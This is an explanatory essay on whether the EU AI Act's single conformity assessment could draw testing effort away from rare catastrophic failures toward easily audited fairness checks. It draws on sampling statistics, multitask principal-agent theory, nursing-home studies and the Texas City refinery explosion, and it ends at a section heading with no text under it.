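# When regulation merges fairness, security and safety requirements into one compliance category

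## How fairness, security and safety are tested, and how the EU certifies products

Since 2019, the European Union has used the term "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence that is lawful, ethical and robust. The term covers fair treatment of people, resistance to attack, freedom from dangerous failure and openness about how a system works, among other things. The EU's AI Act of 2024 turns much of this into one set of legal requirements for high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in uses or products that the Act lists as endangering health, safety or fundamental rights. A company shows in a single assessment that its system meets all the requirements.

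That grouping could change what companies test. Testing budgets and auditors' time are limited, so if one certificate covers bias, hacking and catastrophe, companies and auditors may focus on whatever is easiest to check and gather too little evidence that a system will not fail catastrophically. Even if the law groups these properties and testing is uneven, that does not show that the grouping caused the imbalance. Rare disasters are hard to test for under any law, and testing might be just as uneven if each property had its own statute.

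### One triage program, three properties

A program that ranks emergency patients by urgency can be fair and still be dangerous. Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats people or groups. In one common sense, the program is fair between men and women if it ranks equally ill men and women as equally urgent. Suppose the laboratory changes the units in which it reports lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during severe infection. A reading of 6 is alarming in the new units but normal in the old ones, which the program still uses, so it sends dying patients to the back of the queue, men and women alike. The program is then unsafe, because safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, including harm that nobody intends.

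With the units fixed, the program may be fair and safe in ordinary use but still insecure. Security is resistance to a deliberate attacker who chooses the inputs or tampers with the system. For example, if typing an odd string of letters in the free-text box for symptoms sends a patient to the front of the queue, anyone who learns the string can jump the queue. No ordinary patient would type it, so years of ordinary use would not reveal the flaw. A secure program can also be unfair, for instance by ranking women with chest pain below men with the same symptoms.

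Fairness, security and safety overlap in some cases. Giving women's heart attacks too low a priority is both unfair and dangerous, and a cyberattack on a hospital system can kill patients. But evidence for one property is rarely evidence for another, because the tests work differently.

### How many trials each test needs

A fairness test usually compares average rates between groups. If the program sends 50% of men and 45% of women with chest pain straight to a doctor, an auditor must examine enough patients to tell that gap from chance.

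In a group of n people, an observed rate p varies by chance with variance p(1 − p)/n. The difference between the two groups therefore has variance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.55)/n, or 0.4975/n, and its square root is the standard error. Auditors conventionally accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a gap that does exist (the power). On the normal curve those two demands correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so the true gap of 0.05 must be 2.80 standard errors wide. Solving for n gives

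n = 2.80² × 0.4975 / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 people per group.

That makes about 3,100 records, which a large hospital may well already have. The result does not show whether the gap is unjustified, since the women in the sample may have been less ill, and someone with medical knowledge has to check that. Narrower gaps need larger samples, and telling 50% from 49% takes about 39,000 people per group.

Testing safety against rare failures takes far more trials. Suppose the failure is sending home a patient who then dies, and the hospital wants to show that this happens less than once in a million patients. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below a limit, the tester needs enough failure-free trials that, if p were at the limit, such a run would occur only 5% of the time. With p set to the limit,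 this means (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is approximately −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so n is roughly 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. A limit of one in a million therefore requires about 3 million trials with no failures.

A department that sees 100,000 patients a year would need thirty years to complete the required trials. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. The trials must also be independent and resemble the conditions of use, so a software update or a change in the patient population arguably restarts the count.

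*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports an even stricter limit in aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per operating hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Levy and Perl also observe that the main AI frameworks, including the AI Act, set no such limit. Someone testing an AI system for rare failures therefore has no official value of p to use in the formula.

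Rare events take more testing to detect, whether the test is for fairness or safety. The chest-pain comparison needs relatively few patients because the event it measures is common. If the auditor wanted to know whether the program sends home one dying man in a million but two dying women in a million, the same fairness formula would require more than 23 million patients per group. A safety failure that affects one patient in fifty would show up within an afternoon. Catastrophes are hopefully rare, so testing for them takes many patients.

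Neither calculation works for security. Suppose the string that jumps the queue is eight letters long. There are about 209 billion such strings, so 3 million random ones have roughly a one in 70,000 chance of including the right one. The tester would report a clean run and, by the rule of three, a failure rate below one in a million. That rate would be correct for random strings but useless for judging the risk from an attacker, who needs to find the string only once and can then type it every time. Security testers therefore search for weaknesses instead of sampling inputs. They read the code, reason about where a weakness might lie and try to break in. They report the holes they found and give some account of how hard they looked, but nobody can easily convert those findings into a failure rate.

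Levy and Perl propose an auditable safety certificate that would also make no claim about deliberate attack. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical tool called RoMA would then randomly alter an input many times, record the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time, fit a normal curve to those scores and use the curve to estimate the chance of an error.

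The curve makes it possible to estimate the probability of a rare event from a modest sample, because it extends into the far tail, where the sample has no data. On networks of 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact count, the tool came within 1% of the true probability in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. This result is encouraging for ordinary error rates, but it is much weaker support for a claim about a one-in-a-million event, because that estimate depends on the curve's shape far from the data. Levy and Perl themselves say that the scores do not always follow a normal curve.

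### Why catastrophic failure calls for an argument

Catastrophic-failure assurance is evidence and argument that a system will not cause rare, very large harm. Nobody can run enough trials to show this, so engineers use other methods as well as trials.

Safety engineers start with hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways the system could do harm, what would have to go wrong first, and which safeguards could prevent it. For the triage program, this search should identify the laboratory's units as a possible source of harm. The engineers then add safety margins. A builder who expects a beam to carry one tonne may design it for three, so that the roof doesn't collapse if the estimate is wrong. Finally, they assemble a structured argument, often called a safety case, which breaks the claim that the system is acceptably safe into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each.

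Breaking the claim up makes the numbers manageable. Suppose a nurse's check and an automatic alarm each miss one dangerous ranking in a thousand. By the rule of three, supporting each figure requires only about 3,000 trials without a miss. If the two fail independently, both miss the same patient once in a million. But that figure depends heavily on independence. If one in a hundred of the nurse's misses also silences the alarm, perhaps because both rely on the same faulty reading, the joint rate rises about elevenfold. No number of separate trials on the nurse and on the alarm would reveal this, so somebody has to understand the hospital well enough to ask whether the two can fail together.

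Aviation shows both the strengths of this method and how it can fail. According to Levy and Perl, engineers following a guideline called ARP 4754 assess how critical each aircraft function is and derive its allowable failure probability. A software standard, DO-178, then requires a fully traceable development process. Levy and Perl add that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 are consistent with that claim only because the flight software met its specification. The specification was wrong, and so were assumptions in the hazard analysis behind it.

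Safety cases are hard to audit. The auditor must judge whether the list of hazards is complete and whether the safeguards are independent, and a hazard that nobody thought of will not appear in the document. This requires knowing the field about as well as the engineers do. Even then, two good auditors may disagree, and the company can contest either judgment. Checking a selection rate is easier because the auditor recomputes a number and compares it with a threshold, so two competent auditors will agree.

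### From legal requirement to CE mark

The EU regulates AI systems through a procedure it developed for physical products such as toys, lifts and machinery. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) provides model clauses that lawmakers adapt for each product law. Each law sets out essential requirements and avoids technical detail wherever possible. For example, a toy law can require that loose parts not choke small children, and leave the size of the test cylinder into which no part may fit to a technical standard.

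A harmonised standard is a European technical standard cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows one, the authorities assume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. Manufacturers don't have to use a standard, and under the Decision, lawmakers should word the essential requirements precisely enough to assess a product without one. Still, most firms would rather answer the closed question a standard sets, such as whether a toy's part fits the test cylinder, than the open question of whether the toy is safe. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), standards take an average of six years to develop, and the European Commission proposed changes in October 2026 that it expects to cut this to four.

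Before a product is sold, the provider shows that it meets the legal requirements through a procedure called conformity assessment. The Decision sets out a range of procedures, or modules, from lenient to strict, and requires lawmakers to choose among them in proportion to the risk. Under Module A, the most lenient, the manufacturer carries out the whole assessment itself; the equivalent in the AI Act is called internal control. The manufacturer compiles a technical file containing a description of the product, design drawings, a risk analysis, a list of the standards it applied, calculations and test reports, and then declares on its sole responsibility that the product complies. Module A1 adds tests on specific aspects of every unit. Either an accredited in-house laboratory carries out these tests or a notified body supervises them. A notified body is an independent organisation that a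 state has designated to carry out conformity assessments, and some stricter modules make its involvement compulsory.

The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product. The mark is the manufacturer's own declaration that the product meets all the applicable rules, though shoppers may mistake it for an official seal of approval.

The state checks products mostly after sale. National market surveillance authorities can examine a product and order its maker to fix, withdraw or recall it. One model clause lets them act on "formal non-compliance" alone, such as a missing CE mark, an incorrect declaration or an incomplete technical file. Another lets them order a product off the market if it presents a risk, even if it complies with the law.

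How much this backstop catches depends on how often authorities check products. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports checks on 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before. The Commission calls this surveillance insufficient. Most products therefore reach buyers on the basis of what the manufacturer did and documented before sale.

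### Documentary evidence and test evidence

A manufacturer's records can contain two kinds of evidence. Documentary evidence proves that a procedure or record exists, such as a risk policy, a signed declaration or a named person in charge. Test evidence consists of results from trying the system. Conformity assessment requires both, so *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) describes the AI Act's version as a framework of technical and non-technical assessments, requirements and documentation duties.

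In practice, the distinction between testing a product and checking its documents is blurred, because auditors receive test results as documents. An auditor can confirm that the technical file contains a test report without rerunning the test, and so without learning anything about the product. Hazard analyses allow the same shortcut. An auditor can see within a minute that the file contains one, but might take weeks to discover that it overlooks the laboratory's units.

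Consumer goods show how much checking a product's listing can differ from testing the product itself. Ashton reports on a 2025 sweep of online marketplaces in which authorities checked, among other things, whether listings gave the required information about the manufacturer, and 52% did. From April to June that year, authorities also examined toys and small electronic devices from four large marketplaces, and 84% of the products tested in a laboratory were dangerous. The two percentages should not be compared, and the 84% is a poor guide to toys in general, because the second exercise deliberately targeted imports at particular risk of breaking the rules. But the laboratory tests did find dangers that authorities could not have found by reading the listings.

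Documentary measures can also improve quickly. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports that in a further sweep in 2026, 91% of marketplaces had registered with the EU's product-safety portal and named a contact point for the authorities, up from 53% a year earlier. Registration should speed up recalls, but it does not show whether the gym equipment on sale will hold a person's weight.

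Documents are still useful evidence, especially for AI. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) that a one-off test is inconclusive if a system keeps learning or nobody can inspect its workings. The system's behaviour may change after the test, so how the company monitors it and responds to surprises is also part of the evidence. An assessor learns about that largely from records and audits of the organisation. Jacobs and colleagues want assessments of both the system and the company to be compulsory, since a well-run company can build a dangerous system and a system that passes today may degrade if the company is careless. They also warn providers that, in many cases, a completed conformity assessment does not show that the system meets every mandatory safety requirement.

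## Why testing effort can move to whatever is measured

Selection rates are easier to audit than hazard analyses. This difference can lead a company to neglect rare failures only if the easy checks take time away from the hard ones. That is effort displacement, the shift of work from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that someone measures and rewards.

### Two tasks and one pool of attention

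*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), provides the standard model and uses the American debate over paying teachers by their students' test scores as an example. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

The model has a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. In a simple version, the agent chooses how much attention, t₁ and t₂, to give each of two tasks. The principal sees only a noisy signal of each choice, x₁ = t₁ + ε₁ and x₂ = t₂ + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are random errors with variances σ₁² and σ₂². A test score is such a signal because it depends on both teaching and luck. The principal pays a fixed sum β, plus α₁ for each unit of x₁ and α₂ for each unit of x₂.

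The agent dislikes work beyond a certain amount and dislikes pay that depends on luck. If the two errors are independent, the agent maximises

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ + β − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²).

The first three terms are expected pay. C is the cost of effort, which depends only on total effort because an hour is equally tiring on any task. The last term is the expected pay the agent would give up to avoid the risk in its pay, and r measures how much the agent dislikes risk.

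The agent controls only t₁ and t₂, so the fixed pay and the risk term don't affect how it divides its attention. It adds attention until the reward for one more unit equals the cost of that unit, C′(t₁ + t₂). That cost is the same for both tasks, so the agent works on both only if α₁ = α₂. If α₁ is larger, any attention given to task 2 would earn more on task 1, so the agent gives none to task 2.

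Now suppose nobody can measure task 2, which in the model means σ₂² is infinite. Any reward on x₂ would expose the agent to infinite risk, so the principal has to set α₂ to zero. The agent then puts no effort into task 2 whenever α₁ is above zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a reward, up to a limit. Within that limit, agents don't mind how they divide their time and will follow the principal's wishes, but even a small bonus on one task gives them a reason to prefer it. The assumption matters because agents who worked only for rewards would give the unmeasured task no effort anyway.

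Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why homeowners rarely write such bonuses into contracts, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial clients, who can specify and monitor quality more easily, often include them.

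### A provider with 100 days to spend

Suppose an AI provider willingly spends 100 days on testing before a launch because it wants a product that works. Half of those days go to checks that an auditor can verify, such as comparing rates between groups, and half go to looking for rare failures. The provider loses nothing by testing for up to 100 days in total. If the total, T, is higher than that, it loses (T − 100)²/40 because staff have to put off other work.

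Suppose a regulator introduces a scheme that is worth 1 to the provider for each audited day. The provider adds days until another one costs as much as it earns. One more day costs (T − 100)/20, which reaches 1 when T is 120. The provider spends all 120 days on auditable checks, which earns it 120 minus a cost of 10, or 110. Keeping 50 days for rare failures would leave 70 audited days and earn only 60. The provider therefore stops testing for rare failures, yet the scheme looks like a success because total testing has risen by a fifth. Cutting the reward to 0.01 hardly helps, because the provider still spends all its testing time, now 100.2 days, on auditable checks.

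Product rules more often set a pass mark than reward each audited day. If the provider must show 70 audited days and gains nothing from showing more, it has no reason to test beyond its 100 free days. That leaves 30 days for rare failures, down from 50. The damage depends on where the regulator sets the mark. If the mark is 50 audited days or fewer, the provider already passes and changes nothing, but a mark of 100 or more leaves no free days for rare failures.

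The provider could also split its staff into two teams. Each team can work 50 days at no extra cost, and a team that works t days, where t is more than 50, adds a cost of (t − 50)²/40. With a reward of 1 per audited day, the team doing auditable checks works 70 days. The other team still spends 50 days on rare failures, because the provider can't move those days to auditable checks. Total testing is again 120 days and the extra cost is again 10, so in this example protecting the rare-failure work doesn't reduce total testing.

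The regulator would struggle to fix this by rewarding days spent on rare failures as well, because a day in this example means a day of careful work, and an auditor can't easily verify care. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists this among the reasons contracts are incomplete: some actions are unobservable, and enforcers can't verify others at reasonable cost. If the regulator instead rewards the days engineers book to a hazard analysis, which an auditor can count, the provider can book those days and assign its best people to other work.

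### Evidence from factories and nursing homes

Workers respond to bonuses roughly as the model predicts. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues ran a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories. When a bonus rewarded the number of pieces but not their quality, workers produced more pieces and quality fell.

Evidence about companies is more relevant to regulation. In 2002 the US government began publishing report cards on nursing homes that covered only some aspects of care. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that scores then improved on the reported aspects and got worse on the unreported ones. Lu found no evidence that the homes cut resources for quality, which suggests that they shifted effort instead of reducing it. Demand also became sensitive to the published scores, so the homes stood to gain from improving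 them. This is fairly strong support for displacement in regulated firms, though the report cards concerned everyday care and not rare disasters.

Companies can also concentrate their effort around the time of an inspection. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a working paper on a central inspection of nursing homes, reports that homes improved markedly in several core areas for the inspection and that nearly all the improvements disappeared immediately afterward. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to a home's usual quality. They still predicted which homes were better than others, so a measure that companies prepare for can remain useful for comparing them. But comparison isn't enough for a one-in-a-million failure, because the safest of several systems may still be too dangerous to use.

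### From job design to legal categories

Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask how an employer should divide many small tasks, some measured more accurately than others, between two equally able workers. Each worker divides attention freely and will drop any task that pays less than the others for an extra unit of effort. A strong incentive on one task therefore requires strong incentives on every other task in the same job. Strong incentives are expensive on tasks that are measured inaccurately, because they make pay depend heavily on luck and workers want compensation for the risk.

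An employer dividing work between two identical workers spends least by giving one the hard-to-measure tasks and the other the easily measured ones. The first worker should have a less strenuous job and lower commissions, while the second should have strong incentives. An even split is never best when tasks differ in how much information their signals carry for the effort they need. Separating the tasks lets the employer push the second worker for output without worrying that this worker will neglect something important.

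Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their result depends on strong assumptions. They assume that the employer can group tasks in any way, but a factory worker can't be responsible only for the quantity of a product while a colleague is responsible for its quality. They also assume that measurement errors on different tasks are independent and that no task makes another easier.

The result suggests that the law should treat easily audited properties separately from assurance against catastrophic failure. An authority could then set strict pass marks and large fines for fairness checks, and handle the risk of rare disasters under rules that rely more on expert judgment and less on scores.

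Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory is about employees, and they did not extend it to regulated firms as this section does. A regulator pays no wages. It can allow or block a company's sales and impose fines, but the company must also consider customers and lawsuits. More importantly, requirements in the same legal category need not be the same team's job. In the worked example, rare-failure testing survived because the provider had two budgets. If one compliance team with 100 free days served two separate statutes, and only audited days were rewarded, it would still spend 120 days on auditable checks and none on rare failures. Under a single statute, two protected budgets would preserve the 50 days of rare-failure testing.

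Grouping properties in law affects testing only if it changes how companies or authorities organise their work, which is plausible. A company that needs one certificate may set up one team to get it, with one budget and one manager who answers for the result. An authority may likewise hire one kind of auditor, who has limited time and, like the company, must choose between easy and hard checks. But a company may also organise its testing by engineering discipline, however the statute groups the properties, and then the grouping would make little difference.

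### When effort stays where it is

Displacement may not happen even in a company with one team and a demanding pass mark. One reason is that work on one task can help with another. Suppose a bias audit requires a hospital to record every ranking its triage program makes. Engineers can use the same records to spot that patients with dangerous lactate levels keep ending up at the back of the queue, so the audit has made it easier to look for rare failures.

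The general version of the model captures this by letting the cost of effort depend on t₁ and t₂ separately. The effect of rewarding task 1 depends on the cross-derivative C₁₂, which is the change in the cost of one more unit of task 2 when the agent does slightly more of task 1. Rewarding task 1 reduces work on task 2 if C₁₂ is positive and increases work on both tasks if it is negative. C₁₂ reflects only the agent's own costs. A regulator may find fairness results and hazard analyses more useful together, but that gives the provider no reason to produce both.

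Liability can also stop effort from moving to whatever is measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare an employee, who uses the employer's equipment, with a contractor who owns it. If the employer rewards output, the employee neglects maintenance, because nobody can measure its effect on the equipment's value. The contractor still has a reason to maintain the equipment, having to bear any loss in its value. Fast food shows a similar pattern. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept everything else, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit.

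A company that has to pay for the disasters it causes is in a position like the owner's. Suppose the provider with a single team again earns a reward of 1 per audited day. Its first day on rare failures reduces the damages it expects to pay by 2, and each further day reduces them by 0.02 less than the day before. The provider looks for rare failures for 50 days, after which another day would save no more than an audited day earns. It spends the other 70 days on auditable checks.

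However, a company can't pay more than it owns. If a catastrophe would bankrupt the provider after it had paid 40% of the damages, the first day of testing for rare failures saves it only 0.8. A day spent on audited tests earns 1, so the provider again does no testing for rare failures. Liability works best for accidents that a company could survive, and it may be too weak for a very large disaster unless the company has to carry insurance.

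A regulator could instead hide what it plans to measure. In the model, the agent knows which tasks earn a reward, but a provider that can't predict the audit has less reason to favour particular checks. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which six AI developers compete for users and for scores on public tests. The tests give more weight to reasoning and coding than users' needs justify, so developers who follow the scores invest in the wrong mix of abilities. Keeping the test items and their weights private narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues built the mismatch into the simulation and present their results as hypotheses for others to test. Secrecy also does little to address rare failures if none of the hidden tests covers them.

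### How a weak safety rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a different way a safety rule can lower safety. A developer builds a general-purpose model and brings it to a safety level b₀, at a cost of b₀². A specialist company then adapts it, say for hospitals, and raises safety to b₁ at a cost of (b₁ − b₀)². In the simplest version, the two companies share revenue equal to b₁. If they split it equally, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a final level of 0.5.

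Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the developer now knows that the specialist will have to reach 0.49 however little the developer invests. If the developer invests nothing, it receives half of 0.49, or 0.245, at no cost. Investing as before would leave it with 0.25 − 0.0625, or about 0.19. It therefore invests nothing, the specialist makes the whole investment for a profit of about 0.005, and safety falls to 0.49. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so safety can fall by almost a quarter.

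In Laufer and colleagues' example, the companies also choose a new revenue split once they know the rule. The developer takes 88% of the revenue and invests almost as much as before, but safety still ends at 0.49. Rules for both companies can reverse the result. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, and they share revenue equally, safety doubles to 1. Each company's profit also rises, from about 0.19 to 0.25, because each can rely on the other to invest.

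The model's result comes from free-riding between two companies. In the model, safety is a single number that the regulator can measure perfectly, so neither company has an unmeasured task to neglect. The model gives a reason to worry about weak rules that apply to only one company in a supply chain, but it does not support the idea that grouping fairness with safety weakens safety testing.

Even the narrower worry may depend on the details of the model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) adds competition between several specialists and changes how they bargain with the developer over fees. Tsoy also assumes that accidents become rarer as companies collect more safety training data, following a curve taken from machine-learning research. In this model, a minimum safety level never reduces the combined investment, and it has no effect if it is below what the specialists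 would reach anyway. Higher penalties for accidents increase investment, though very strict rules may drive companies out of the market. But Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement, so the disagreement between the two models doesn't settle what happens when the regulator can't tell how safe a system is.

### What would confirm or refute displacement

Displacement is a change over time, so a single look at a provider's testing can't establish it. A provider that spends 95 days on auditable checks and 5 on rare failures may have done the same before any rule existed. Stronger evidence would be that rare-failure testing fell after a rule began to reward auditable checks, but didn't fall at similar providers the rule doesn't cover. Total testing is a poor guide, because it rises by 20 days in the worst case of the worked example.

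Lu could compare reported and unreported aspects of care because both appeared in the data. A rare failure may not appear for decades, so researchers would have to examine the work itself, including how much time skilled staff spend on rare failures and how thorough their hazard analyses are. Companies seldom publish records of this work, although investigators may obtain them after a disaster. They did so at the Texas City refinery, where managers had wrongly taken low injury rates as a sign that the plant was protected against explosions.

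To show that grouping is responsible, researchers would also need to compare legal systems. If grouping is responsible, rare-failure testing should fall further where one certificate covers everything than where separate laws set equally measurable requirements, and it should fall less in companies that keep separate teams. If companies do just as little of this testing under separate laws, the difficulty of measuring rare failures is probably enough to explain the shortage. If rare-failure testing holds steady or grows after a grouped rule takes effect, while similar companies outside the rule show no such growth, then displacement did not happen there.

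## The Texas City refinery: injury rates mistaken for protection against explosions

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published the main account of its causes in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). That morning, workers were restarting a unit that makes components for gasoline. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower without draining any. The tower overfilled, relief valves opened, and the liquid poured into a drum whose stack vented into the air. It shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum.

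The tower's normal liquid level was six and a half feet, according to the Chemical Safety Board's press release *Full Board to Weigh Recommendations to OSHA, Oil Industry, BP, and Union* (2007). Twenty minutes before the explosion the level had reached 158 feet, while a miscalibrated instrument showed less than nine feet and falling. BP's managers were similarly mistaken about the safety of the whole refinery. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". The Board concluded that BP's management had treated injury rates as a measure of overall safety.

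At the agency's urging, BP set up a second inquiry, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chair, former Secretary of State James Baker. It examined safety management at all five of BP's US refineries, with instructions not to assign blame or repeat the investigation into the explosion's causes.

### Personal safety and process safety

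Personal safety means preventing accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time, such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and energy under control by preventing leaks, excess pressure, corrosion and metal fatigue. A company can improve personal safety by getting workers to wear seat belts and follow site rules, but process safety depends on inspecting pipes, testing alarms and working out how a unit could fail.

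BP managed both under one policy, called "Getting Health, Safety, and the Environment Right". The policy set expectations for both kinds of safety, but it required the refining business to report deaths, injuries, illnesses, spills and chemical releases, and no explicit indicators of process safety. The usual measure of injuries was the recordable injury rate, which follows a definition from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator:

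rate = recordable injuries and illnesses × 200,000 / hours worked.

The injury rate is calculated per 200,000 hours, the number that 100 full-time employees work in a year, and it excludes deaths. In July 2004, Texas City's managers reported a "best ever" rate to a visiting BP executive, two months after a contractor had died in a fall. Two more workers died that September, when hot water and steam burned them.

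Injuries are common enough that managers of a large site can see within a year whether the injury rate is improving. A year without an explosion is much weaker evidence about the risk of explosions. If poor maintenance doubled the frequency of explosions from one in 30 years to one in 15, the chance of a year without one would fall only from about 97% to 94%.

BP had warning signs that occurred more often than explosions. An oil fire or explosion usually begins when flammable material escapes from the equipment, and Texas City recorded 399 such escapes in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. According to figures BP gave the Baker Panel, the refinery's backlog of overdue equipment inspections fell from 8,050 in 2000 to 1,641 in 2003, then rose to 1,788 in 2004, when overdue tank inspections jumped from 9 to 342. The rising number of leaks should have worried anyone who was watching it, even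 though process safety was not getting worse on every measure.

### How the injury rate shaped decisions

Few people had a financial reason to watch the leaks. Under the bonus plan at Texas City, cost targets determined 50% of the payout and safety 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure in the plan was the injury rate. The Baker Panel saw no process-safety measures in managers' performance contracts from before 2006.

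Reports to senior management had the same gap. The refining and marketing division's 2004 report to BP's chief executive praised "real advancements" in safety and related areas, but left out three major accidents at Texas City that year. Staff also combined the refineries' figures when passing them upward, so a bad trend at one refinery was hard to see from London. Even for 2005, the year of the explosion, the annual safety report to a committee of BP's directors mainly tracked injuries and environmental performance.

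The Baker Panel found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, which gave its executives false confidence. A BP vice-president told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. Meanwhile, the refinery expanded a program in which employees watched one another work and reported unsafe behaviour. They filed 48,000 observations in 2004, but the program did not usually cover process safety.

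After three serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, three BP engineers, one of whom managed process safety at Texas City, published an article warning that days lost to injury were a poor guide to process safety. In August 2004 Texas City's process safety manager told plant managers that process safety was easy to ignore because accidents were so rare. A Texas City business plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

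Managers also changed jobs too quickly to face the consequences of neglect. Texas City had eight plant managers in about six years, an average of about nine months each. Consultants who surveyed the refinery in late 2004 reported that managers' records on individual safety counted for or against them while they were in charge. Skimping on equipment was more acceptable, because any accident might happen after they had left.

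### Audits that checked the paperwork

BP's auditors inspected process safety at Texas City in 2001 and 2004. Each audit lasted a week and mainly covered management systems, not what workers did. Neither produced a finding specific to the unit that later exploded. The Baker Panel objected that BP's audits focused on whether legally required systems existed and didn't establish whether they made the refineries safer.

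The unit had the documents an auditor would look for, except a study of the tower's pressure-relief system, which federal rules required and which was 13 years overdue. Engineers completed a hazard analysis in 1993 and revised it in 1998 and 2003, but never identified the danger that an overfilled tower would send liquid into the drum and out of the stack. Before the fatal restart, staff ticked off procedure steps that nobody had completed and marked an outdated version of the procedure as current. The maintenance software let workers close a repair order without making the repair.

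Better audits alone might not have prevented the explosion, because BP often failed to act on what auditors found. According to the Chemical Safety Board, auditors had already identified many of the weaknesses that contributed to the explosion. In the 2004 audit, they noted that the refinery had no engineering calculations for many relief valves and had known this for about ten years. At the end of that year, the refinery had completed only 33% of the corrective actions from its process-safety investigations.

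OSHA made a similar mistake to BP's by concentrating inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, although it had enforced a separate process-safety standard since 1992. It had carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, and few of its inspectors were trained to do them. After the explosion, it found 301 wilful violations and fined BP $21 million. An investigator at the Chemical Safety Board said the accident would probably not have happened if BP had fully followed the standard. Separate rules for catastrophic accidents therefore gave little protection while OSHA chose where to inspect by injury rates.

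### Documented links and inferences

Investigators found something close to a test of effort displacement, the shift of effort from unrewarded work to rewarded work. Until 2003, the refinery's bonus formula included the share of process-safety actions that staff completed. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, below the 90% target. The refinery's process safety manager said it had fallen since BP removed the measure from the formula.

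This is the pattern that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, but it comes from one refinery over two years, with no comparison site. Closing an action is partly paperwork, so the earlier 95% closure rate may overstate how much work staff had done. Nobody measured how many hours moved from process safety to personal safety, so it is still an inference that personal safety crowded out process safety.

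Budget cuts are a competing explanation. Capital spending at the refinery fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000, and maintenance spending fell by 41% during the 1990s. Many of those cuts came before BP took over the refinery in its 1999 merger with Amoco. BP then sought a 25% cut in its refineries' fixed costs. In 2002, engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, which would have safely burned off the escaping vapour. The refinery chose a cheaper option, saving money on process safety without moving the effort to personal safety. The Chemical Safety Board determined that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe.

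The Chemical Safety Board concluded that spending cuts had impaired process safety, but the Baker Panel lacked enough information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to save costs. Spending cuts and reliance on injury rates can also work together, since a good injury rate makes it easier to believe that cuts are doing no harm.

BP's other refineries also relied on injury measures in their bonus plans, but their safety cultures differed. In the Baker Panel's survey, 54% of operators at Toledo, Ohio, disagreed that management gave process safety a high priority in practice, compared with 29% at Texas City and 12% at Cherry Point, Washington. Cherry Point's stronger safety culture largely dated from before BP bought the refinery. So rewarding low injury rates doesn't inevitably ruin a refinery's process safety culture, although the panel's consultants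 found overdue inspections at all five sites.

### Separate indicators and their later effect

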